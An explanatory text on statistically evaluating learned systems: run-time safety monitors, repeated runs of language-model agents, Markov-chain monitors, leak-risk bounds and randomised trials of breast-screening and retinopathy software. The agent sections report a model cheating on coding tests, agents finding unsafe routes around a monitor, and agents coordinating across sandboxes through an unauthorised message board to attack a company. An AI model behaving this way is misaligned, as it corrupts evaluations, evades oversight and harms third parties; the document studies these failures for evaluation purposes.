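Some failures happen too quickly for evidence to build up. In several of the robot's tasks, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor raised an alarm. The betting rule limits the evidence from such runs, because while B rises steadily, no permitted stake can multiply the capital by more than the ratio of B's final value to its initial value. A run that starts at B = 0.2 and moves straight to an unsafe state with B = 1 therefore produces a capital of at most 5, below the 20 needed for an alarm. The adaptive rule can exceed this ratio only if B also falls along the way, because it can stop betting during the falls.

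A run can also become unsafe while the certificate is valid. If B(x₀) is 0.1, the certificate allows up to one run in ten to become unsafe, and such a run may contain no evidence against the certificate. Cao and colleagues state that their monitor tests the certificate and does not predict individual accidents. The absence of alarms also does not show that the certificate is valid.

Errors in perception are even harder to handle. The monitor calculates B from the observed state, and Cao and colleagues leave systems with incomplete observations to future work. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian and the monitor uses the detector's output, B will be low because the road appears empty. Ruchkin and colleagues note the same problem with the underwater vehicle, whose distance from an obstacle is known only from its own sonar. A second sensor helps to the extent that it fails under different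 conditions from the first.

Monitoring a single run also cannot detect a change in the frequency of rare events. If new road markings raise a car's crash probability from one in a million runs to one in 10,000, a typical run looks the same as before. Detecting the change requires data from a fleet, and the false-alarm limit then has to cover many runs. Cao and colleagues reset the capital at the start of each run, so a fleet with α = 0.05 could average up to 50 false alarms per 1,000 runs. Keeping the probability of any false alarm in those 1,000 runs below 5% would mean using α = 0.00005 in each, which raises the threshold from 20 to 20,000 and delays real alarms.

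## Repeated runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent may edit a spreadsheet in one run and cancel a customer's flight in the next, whereas a fleet of cars repeats one task under changing conditions. The agent may also act differently when it gets the same request twice. Evaluators can still run it many times and count failures, but they first have to define the system, the tasks it will get and what counts as a failure.

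### The system and its tasks

The language model is one part of an agent. Developers also write its standing instructions, connect it to tools such as a browser or a command line, give it a memory, and add filters that block some inputs or actions. Any of these can change the failure rate. For example, an agent that drafts e-mails can send a confidential contract to the wrong company only if it has a "send" tool.

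A failure rate applies only to the complete configuration that was tested. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who update or replace the model must re-estimate the rate from new runs.

An agent's failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If an agent fails at 1% of calendar requests and 20% of payments, its overall rate is about 2% when one request in twenty is a payment and 10.5% when half are. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks for their difficulty or variety, so the average failure rate on a benchmark matches the rate in use only if users ask for the same mix.

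### Deciding whether a run succeeded

Success is harder to define for an agent that writes software than for a braking car. Evaluators can measure whether the car stopped in time, but the agent may pass the automatic tests by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR found cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the measurement. METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculated its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when cheating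 was counted as success.

METR also tried discarding the runs with cheating. According to R&D World, that gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator discards the four attempts. Discarding them can bias the result, because an agent may cheat mostly on tasks it cannot do honestly, and the remaining tasks are then easier than the original set. More runs do not settle which rule is right, so the evaluator has to choose one that fits the claim.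 In a safety study, the cheating may itself be the violation to count.

### Variation between tasks and between repeats

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Let pᵢ be the probability that an agent succeeds at task i. If k attempts at that task are independent, the agent succeeds in all of them with probability pᵢᵏ, and the evaluator averages this probability over the tasks. The table compares three agents that each succeed in 80% of single attempts.

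| Success probability by task | All of five attempts | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 33% | 99.97% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the rest | 54% | 99.5% |
| 100% on four fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

A company that gives an agent the same job every day needs every attempt to succeed. If someone can recognise a correct result and discard the rest, one success is enough. The corresponding safety measure is the probability of at least one violation in k attempts, which is 1 minus the probability that all k are safe.

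Estimating the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task requires several runs of that task. If the agent succeeds in s of m runs of task i, C(s, k)/C(m, k) is an unbiased estimate of this probability, pᵢᵏ. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, the estimate is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, but this method overestimates the probability on average.

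The two kinds of variation also determine how an evaluator should spend a fixed number of runs. With n randomly chosen tasks and m independent runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

V_task/n + V_run/(nm),

where V_task is the variance of pᵢ between tasks and V_run is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For the agent in the middle row of the table, V_task is 0.04 and V_run is 0.12. A single run of each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Ten runs of each reduce it to 2.3 points, but single runs of 1,000 different tasks reduce it to 1.3. If the aim is only the average, new tasks are worth more than repeats.

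Repeated runs can add almost no information when the model's output hardly varies. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) gave four sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model simple tests of tool choice. The model played a character who likes either blue or red, read messages such as "The sky is beautiful", and had to call one tool if the speaker was similar to the character and another if the speaker was different. They tried each of four messages three times in each role, with the temperature at zero, which makes the model favour its most probable output. All three attempts ended the same way in 29 of the 32 combinations of model, message and role, and the model got stuck in the other three.

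The two larger versions passed every test, while the two smaller ones chose wrong tools, made too few calls or never finished. With 24 correct attempts out of 24, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is 12% if the attempts are independent. If the three repeats of each test are effectively copies, there are only eight independent results and the limit is 31%.

### What repeated runs cost

Blando and colleagues measured the extra resources a simulation needs when it includes a language model. They used the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of two groups live on a grid and move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In their version, one of about 320 simulated residents used a language model to classify its neighbours, and the others used the ordinary rule.

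A statistical model checker estimated the share of satisfied residents at each of 60 steps, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 10 percentage points. The original and modified versions each needed only 20 simulations. These took about 2 seconds for the original and nearly two and a half hours (8,917 seconds) for the modified version, which made 61 calls to the language model per simulation, at about 7.3 seconds per call.

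Supporting a failure probability of at most 0.001 requires 2,995 failure-free runs, which would take one machine about 15 days at that speed. Evaluators can use many machines, but agents that write software or search the web may need far more calls per run.

Blando and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions' results. This is weak evidence that the language model classified the neighbours correctly, because one resident in 320 can directly change the share of satisfied residents by only 0.3 percentage points, which is far too small a change to detect with those intervals.

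### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

A single run of an agent may contain dozens of steps. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use these steps to predict violations before they happen. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has five steps:

1. Choose yes-or-no statements that bear on the requirement, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is an abstract state.
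2. Record runs and translate each into a sequence of abstract states.
3. Count how often each state follows each other state. With the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, for example, 31 of 184 transitions led to the stove being on, or 16.8%.
4. Add 1 to the count for every transition that is physically possible, and recalculate the shares.
5. During operation, find the current abstract state and use the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability that the run stays safe. Intervene if it falls below a threshold θ.

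The fourth step avoids the problem of zero counts in the taxiing aircraft's matrices. If three transitions are possible from a state with 184 observations, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%, instead of zero.

Wang and colleagues state that 185 to 1,016 runs are needed, depending on the model, for 95% confidence that the calculated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. Hoeffding's inequality gives 185 for counting failures with the same margin, so the Markov chain does not reduce the number of runs, but it does provide a separate prediction for each state. A stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once takes 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household models and an impractical number for the driving models.

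The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario or household task. Wang and colleagues say they wanted to see whether the warnings were useful with little data, not to certify the models. A failure rate estimated by simply counting failures in 30 runs would have a Hoeffding margin of ±25 percentage points.

The driving experiments used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven test scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Stricter thresholds gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. At θ = 0.5, the monitor flagged 75% of safe runs. At θ = 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but flagged every safe run, so the earlier warnings mean little. The zero false-alarm rate at θ = 0.3 is also uncertain, because the safe runs came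 from only six scenarios.

The household agent used GPT-4o-mini. When the monitor predicted danger, one version stopped the run, and the other added a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent continue. The last two columns compare each result with that of the agent without a monitor.

| Response to predicted danger | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Unsafe runs that remain | Completed tasks that remain |
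|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 72% | 82% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 53% | 69% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13% | 34% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 6% | 18% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 35% | 80% |

Stopping runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion. Stopping at θ = 0.3 is only slightly better than that. Warning the agent works much better, preventing about two thirds of the unsafe runs and keeping four fifths of the completed tasks. However, Wang and colleagues learned a separate chain for each task, so the monitor needs recorded runs of a new task before it can help.

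Evidence from other kinds of agents is less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that handle customers' transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty. They also conclude that the guarantees of run-time monitors cover only single steps or short periods.

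### What the abstract states leave out

In a Markov chain, the future depends on the past only through the current state. A language model's next action depends on the text in its context, which can include the run's whole history, so two runs in the same abstract state can have very different futures.

Suppose the stove is on and the agent is outside the kitchen. In half the recorded runs, the agent had written itself a reminder, and it came back in time in all of those runs and no others. The chain gives every such run a 50% chance of staying safe, although the real chance is 100% with a reminder and zero without one. Recording more runs makes the 50% estimate more precise, but it will still be wrong for each individual run.

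Time limits cause a similar error. One traffic rule that Wang and colleagues used requires a car to move within 100 control cycles after the light turns green. A car that always starts after exactly 50 cycles never breaks the rule. But in the chain, one start in 50 cycles becomes a 2% chance of starting in each cycle, which implies a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of missing the deadline.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error bound does not cover a poor choice of states. An evaluator can check for this by grouping visits to a state by what happened earlier and comparing what happened next. If runs with and without a reminder continue differently, the state should include whether there was a reminder. But each added yes-or-no statement can double the number of states, and 30 runs then leave many of them with little or no data.

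The opposite choice is to put all the text into the state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this for text generation without tools. It treats every possible text so far as a separate state and takes the transition probabilities directly from the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The Markov assumption is then true, but the number of states grows exponentially. With three possible tokens at each step, there are 59,049 possible texts after ten steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty.

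To keep the model small, Gross and colleagues include only the most probable tokens and combine the rest into a state where the analysis stops. If the included tokens cover 90% of the probability at every step, then after ten steps the analysis covers only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total probability. The calculated probability of a harmful text is therefore a lower limit, and the true value can be up to 65 percentage points higher. Unusual outputs are particularly likely to be left out.

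### Errors in a chain of tools

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate the risk that an agent leaks private data when the tools that detect and remove it are imperfect. In their example, an agent uses a tool to remove private data from file A, adds file B, copies the result and sends it to another company. File A contains private data with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1.

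The message leaks private data if file B contains some, or if file A does and the tool fails. If these events are independent, the probability is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

Without assuming independence, the risk can be as high as 0.300. The worst case occurs if the tool fails only when file A contains private data and file B does not. A company that blocks messages with a risk of 0.300 or more would let this message through if it assumed independence.

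The gap is much larger when several checks must all fail. Suppose the agent runs the same removal tool on a file twice, and each run has a 0.1 probability of failure. If the runs were independent, the probability that both fail would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But a tool that misses an unusual telephone number the first time will probably miss it again, so the risk may still be 0.1.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues find the highest risk that any relationship between the errors could produce. An exact calculation must consider every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each added event. Their faster method tracks only the probability of each event and each pair of events. It can overestimate the worst-case risk but never underestimates it. On recorded sequences of computer commands it took an average of 0.22 seconds, fast enough to check an action before the agent carries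 it out.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues compared their method with a simulation that assumes independence. At risk thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the simulation flagged only 60%, 70% and 64% of the command sequences whose worst-case risk was too high. The independence assumption explains only part of this shortfall, because the simulation also drew each error rate at random from its possible range. When they used the upper end of the range instead, the simulation flagged 96%, 83% and 94%. Their method never underestimates the worst case, so it necessarily flagged all of these sequences. The more informative result is that it flagged few or no acceptable sequences.

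These tests do not measure how often real agents leak data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the tools' error rates at random and left out the longer sequences, for which they could not calculate the exact answer. They also assume that an attacker cannot change the error rates, but an attacker could do so by disguising a telephone number so that the removal tool misses it.

Assuming independence can also overstate risk. When one file with private data is enough for a leak, the total risk is lower if files tend to contain private data together than if they are unrelated. In a test with strongly related files and a threshold of 0.2, nearly 40% of the simulation's blocks were unnecessary.

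The worst-case calculation becomes useless in long runs. If an agent combines 50 files that each contain private data with probability 0.02, the probability that at least one contains private data is 0.02 if either all of them do or none do, 0.64 if the files are independent, and 1 in the worst case. To justify a figure below 1, the evaluator has to find out how the files are related.

### Safety layers that share a language model

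Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing an agent's safety checks into three layers, because the information each check needs becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before the robot sets off, the first layer checks its plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules. The second checks whether current conditions permit the plan, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements and stops it if someone steps into the corridor.

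If U, O and F stand for the three layers doing their jobs, the probability of a safe run is

Pr(U) × Pr(O given U) × Pr(F given U and O).

This formula does not assume independence, but the evaluator needs the second and third rates for runs where the earlier layers worked. An evaluator who has only the three separate rates can still conclude that the probability of a safe run is at least their sum minus 2, which is 0.91 when each rate is 0.97.

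All three layers may use the same language model and fail on the same request. Bensalem and colleagues observe that such shared failures make an estimate that assumes independence too pessimistic. That estimate gives a 0.913 probability of a safe run, but the probability is 0.97 if the layers always fail together. The estimate is too low because each layer has its own job and a single failure is enough to make the run unsafe. If all three layers instead try to catch the same harmful action, assuming independence makes the estimate too optimistic, as it does when an agent runs the same removal tool twice.

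The paper also gives a lower bound that adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together, but this bound is wrong as printed. If all three layers always fail together, each of the three pairs adds 0.03, so the bound becomes 0.91 + 0.09 = 1.00, although only 97% of runs are safe. Adding only two pairs, in any combination, gives a valid bound, which is 0.97 here.

Bensalem and colleagues say the layers' rates are difficult to estimate because each step depends on the earlier ones and the same instruction can produce different plans. Because of this dependence, steps cannot be treated as independent samples. Complete runs can still be independent if the evaluator draws each task at random, resets the agent's memory and environment, and keeps the model unchanged. Differences between plans for the same request are ordinary random variation.

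### Forecasting rare outputs

A developer may test a few thousand requests before release and receive millions afterwards, so some rare outputs may appear only after release. Importance sampling can make rare outputs more common in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) instead extrapolates from the test requests that come closest to producing the unwanted output, using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

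The method starts from the probability that a particular request produces the output. If the output is one exact piece of text, an evaluator can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive tokens. The model doesn't have to generate the text, so the evaluator can measure probabilities far below one in a million from a single request. The highest probability in a sample of requests rises as the sample grows, and the forecast extends that rise to the number of requests expected in use.

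A common way to extrapolate is to plot ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of requests, where p is the highest probability of the output on any single request, and extend the line. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁹ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 requests, 0.2% for 100,000 and 1.7% for a million. An output that would almost certainly never appear in the test therefore becomes likely enough to matter in use.

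The forecast is sensitive to the few requests that determine the line. If the highest probability among the first 100 had been 10⁻⁸, the forecast for a million requests would be 0.3%, nearly six times lower.

The error is larger if the dangerous requests are of a different kind from those in the sample. Suppose one user in 50,000 knows a wording that produces the output half the time. There is a 98% chance that 1,000 test requests contain no such wording, and the extrapolated line would not reveal it. A million requests in use would contain about 20 with such a wording and produce the output about ten times. Users can also share a wording that works, which changes the distribution of requests after the developer has made the forecast.

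### Agents that exchange information

Every calculation that treats separate runs as independent assumes that the agents cannot influence one another. Evaluators usually try to prevent such influence by giving each agent its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. That separation failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation.

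Those 1,200 runs cannot be counted as independent tests. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of runs would reduce the effective sample size to about 92, and runs in which agents pass on working methods could be far more strongly correlated. When agents communicate, one agent's discovery can turn a rare failure into hundreds of failures within hours, whereas without communication it would affect only one run.

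An evaluator can look for communication between runs by checking network records and shared files, and by comparing the results of agents that ran together with those of agents that ran alone. If agents will be able to communicate in use, the whole group is the system, and all 1,200 agents together make up a single run. Isolating them in the test would give the failure rate of a different system.

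## Randomised trials of people working with a learned system

People who act on a learned component's output are part of the system. In breast screening, a neural network may give each mammogram a risk score, but a radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The number of cancers found depends on the network, the radiologist and how the score changes the radiologist's judgement. Nobody has a reliable model of that last effect, but a randomised trial can measure the combined result without one.

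### What random allocation adds

Each woman has two possible outcomes: Y₁ if the programme uses the software and Y₀ if it does not. Let the outcome be 1 if screening misses a cancer and 0 otherwise. Only one of the two ever happens, so nobody can observe the software's effect on an individual. But if chance decides which procedure each woman gets, both groups are random samples from the same operating distribution, D. The share of misses in the first group minus the share in the second then estimates

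E[Y₁] − E[Y₀],

where E is the average over D. Age, breast density and factors that nobody recorded affect both groups equally, apart from chance differences that the confidence interval covers. Without random allocation, the clinics that adopt the software might also have the better radiologists.

The estimate applies to the whole arrangement, including its faults. Researchers usually analyse people in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. In the Swedish trial described below, the software failed to process 342 examinations, which then got the standard reading. The trial still counted them in the software group, because a clinic that bought the software would have such failures too.

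### The non-inferiority margin

Software that halves radiologists' reading would be useful even if it found no extra cancers. The evaluator then has to show that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a tolerable amount, called the non-inferiority margin, which must be set beforehand. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small trial will usually find none.

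Suppose the existing programme misses 2 cancers per 1,000 women and the margin is 20%. The new programme may then miss up to 2.4 per 1,000, a ratio of 1.2. The trial succeeds only if the whole 95% interval for the ratio is below 1.2.

| Observed ratio | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 to 1.13 | non-inferior |
| 0.95 | 0.70 to 1.29 | undecided, because there were too few cases |
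| 1.10 | 1.02 to 1.19 | non-inferior, but worse than the old programme |

The last row is consistent. Whoever set the 20% margin accepted up to 20% more missed cancers in return for another benefit, and statistics cannot determine whether that trade-off is right.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could be used to select the women whose mammograms needed only one reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the trial took place during ordinary screening at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022, and that only 0.2% of women opted out. A computer randomly assigned each woman to a group after staff had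 taken her images, and neither she nor those staff knew which group she was in.

In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, the procedure was as follows:

1. The program Transpara, version 1.7.0, gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could then switch on marks that showed suspicious areas.
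4. The software flagged the highest 1% or so as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The same 16 radiologists read images from both groups, and each rolled a die before every session to decide which group's images to read. In either group, they could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

The trial had a safety check after 80,000 women. The researchers could have stopped it if the software group's detection rate was only 3 per 1,000, but the rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported detection and workload for all participants.

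The primary outcome, interval cancer, took longer to assess. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

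| Outcome | With software (53,043 women) | Two readers (52,872 women) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

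The software reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. The preset margin allowed 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20, and the upper confidence limit of 1.18 was just inside it. For rare events, the standard error of the log ratio is about √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.151, which reproduces the published interval. With 84 interval cancers in the software group instead of 82, the upper limit would have been 1.21 and the trial would have missed its primary goal.

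Lång and colleagues expected at least 80% power from 100,000 women. But at the control group's interval-cancer rate, a procedure exactly as good as double reading would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing, so the plan probably assumed that the software would help. To give an equally good procedure an 80% chance of passing, a trial would need about 540,000 women.

The trial therefore gives good evidence against a large increase in interval cancers, but it does not establish a decrease. Gommers and colleagues report fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59. They present this comparison as descriptive. The same approximation gives an interval of 0.49 to 1.08 for the ratio.

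### What the extra detected cancers mean

Finding 76 more cancers is a benefit only if those cancers would have caused harm. Screening also finds some that never would have, and treating them harms the woman. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, with three in each group.

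Adding detected and interval cancers gives 420 in the software group and 355 in the control group. Random allocation should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers at the start. The surplus of 65 must therefore reflect cancers that would otherwise have been found more than two years later or never, along with some chance variation. If the software mainly brings diagnosis forward, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in its group.

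Overdiagnosis also raises the trial's sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening detected, because a harmless cancer counts as a successful detection. Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with the software (95% interval 76.4–84.2%) and 73.8% without it (68.9–78.3%), at the same specificity of 98.5%.

### Why stand-alone accuracy could not predict this

Before the trial, researchers had tested the software on stored mammograms. For example, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had software score mammograms from 429 women who later had an interval cancer (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*). According to the 2023 trial paper, studies of the version used in MASAI found that 87–90% of screen-detected cancers and 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10.

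If a score of 10 had always led to detection, the software would have cut interval cancers by 45%, from 93 to about 51. The trial's group had 82, and its confidence interval excludes a reduction that large. A high score finds a cancer only if a radiologist acts on it. For a woman with cancer,

Pr(detection) = Σ (over scores s) Pr(score s) × Pr(recall, given that the readers see s).

Tests on stored images estimate how often the software gives cancers a high score. How often the programme finds those cancers also depends on the readers, whose decisions can change when they see the score. Suppose the software gives a score of 10 to 88 of 100 women with cancer. If readers recall 90% of these women and half of the other 12, the programme finds 85 cancers. After many false alarms, readers might recall only 75% of the women with a score of 10 and, if low scores also reassure them, only a quarter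 of the other 12. The programme then finds 69 cancers, although the software's accuracy has not changed.

The radiologists in the MASAI trial often overruled the software. Among the first 40,000 women in the group screened with the software, it flagged 490 as extra high risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have raised the recall rate from 2.2% to 7.2%. By overruling the software, the radiologists kept false positives down, but they may also have dismissed some correct warnings.

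Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the readers. There was roughly one detected cancer per 14 examinations with a score of 10, and about one per 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. They expected readers who knew this to recall more readily when the score was 10 and less readily when it was 1 to 7. Because false positives did not increase, they saw no sign of harmful automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too easily. This is reassuring about high scores, but too much trust in low scores would lead to missed cancers, and the interval-cancer data do not rule out a modest increase in missed cancers.

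Lång and colleagues cite a study in which the detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after clinics introduced an older type of detection software, with no parallel rise in invasive cancers. The software also increased false positives and costs, and they conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

How a clinic uses the software also matters. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two prospective studies that did not randomise women. In ScreenTrustCAD, software replaced one of two radiologists, and the detection ratio was 1.04 (1.00–1.09). In the Korean study AI-STREAM, software assisted a single reader, and detection rose by 13.8%. The pooled ratio for all three studies was 1.13 (0.83–1.55), but the review advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

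Simulations of reading programmes have to assume how readers will respond to the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software raised detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. But the remaining radiologists had made their decisions without the software, and might decide differently if they worked with it. The study also ran the software at 12 live sites, without affecting care, and found a distribution shift that changed the software's stand-alone performance and required a new threshold.

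### A trial without a control group: IDx-DR

If software makes the diagnosis alone, no reader can overrule it, so a simpler trial may be enough. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy*, tested it on 900 people at ten primary-care sites. Specialist photographers and graders also examined everyone more thoroughly, and the trial treated their verdict as correct. Based on these results, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, its first authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine.

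The trial had a single arm and targets, set in advance, of sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. For more-than-mild disease, the software achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8–91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3–92.7%). The sensitivity estimate met its target, but its interval extended below 85%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity was above the target.

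Abràmoff and colleagues also made the share of people with readable images an endpoint. It was 96.1%, as 33 of the 852 people with a reference diagnosis got no result because of poor image quality. Ten of those 33 had the disease. Counting them as missed lowers the observed sensitivity from 87.4% (173 of 198) to 83.2% (173 of 208). If a clinic refers everyone with unreadable images to a specialist, it misses none of the ten, but that referral procedure also needs testing.

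An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons why sensitivity was lower in the trial. The trial's reference examination covered more than twice as much of the retina as the earlier one, and the trial avoided some of the selection in laboratory datasets. Also, clinic staff with four hours' training took the images that the software analysed. People therefore affect even an autonomous system through the images they give it.

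In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) report that only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) at a German diabetes hospital got a result. Staff could not obtain images from 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. Among patients with a result, the software's four-level grade matched the eye specialist's in 54.2%, was too severe in 41.0% and too mild in 4.8%.

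Staff at the hospital never gave drops to widen the pupils and could not retake pictures after the software had rejected them. In the 2018 trial, which allowed both, 23.6% of participants needed drops and about a third needed at least one retry. At the hospital, only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm got a result. One nurse obtained no image from 15.8% of her patients and another from 3.3%, though the two groups of patients may have differed. A medical student's share of unreadable results fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of 196 days.

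The two studies show that the 96.1% figure applies to a procedure with eye drops and retries, and that a clinic which omits them needs its own figure. They do not show that the software got worse. Neither study can show whether patients kept more of their sight than they would have with ordinary referral to an eye specialist, which would require a randomised trial.

### Limits of the randomised evidence

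MASAI's result comes from one country, one reading centre, one make of X-ray machine and one version of the software. Its 16 readers were mostly experienced. The confidence intervals reflect the number of women, but having the same 16 people read images from another 50,000 women would reveal little about how other radiologists respond to the scores. The NHS has started its own trial, EDITH (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says it will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether one specialist assisted by software is enough for most images.

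Software also changes faster than trials can evaluate it. Lång and colleagues plan to store the MASAI mammograms and run later versions of the software on them. This can show whether a new version gives known cancers lower scores, but not what the radiologists would have done with the new scores, so a large change in the scores would again leave the programme's result uncertain.

Even a trial of this size can miss a small increase in harm. The upper limit of 1.18 allows for 18% more interval cancers, or about 320 more per million women screened at the control group's rate. If a harm never occurred among the 53,043 women in the software group, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about one in 17,700. Some women may also be worse off even when there is an overall benefit. Radiologists using the software found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared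 with 40 in the control group. The ratio of 0.77 has an interval from 0.48 to 1.23, so the difference may be due to chance.

Radiologists may also change how they use the software during a trial. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the software better. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones gives 94 cancers detected with the software and 59 without it among the last 26,000 or so women, a ratio of about 1.6. Chance could explain the difference between the two periods.

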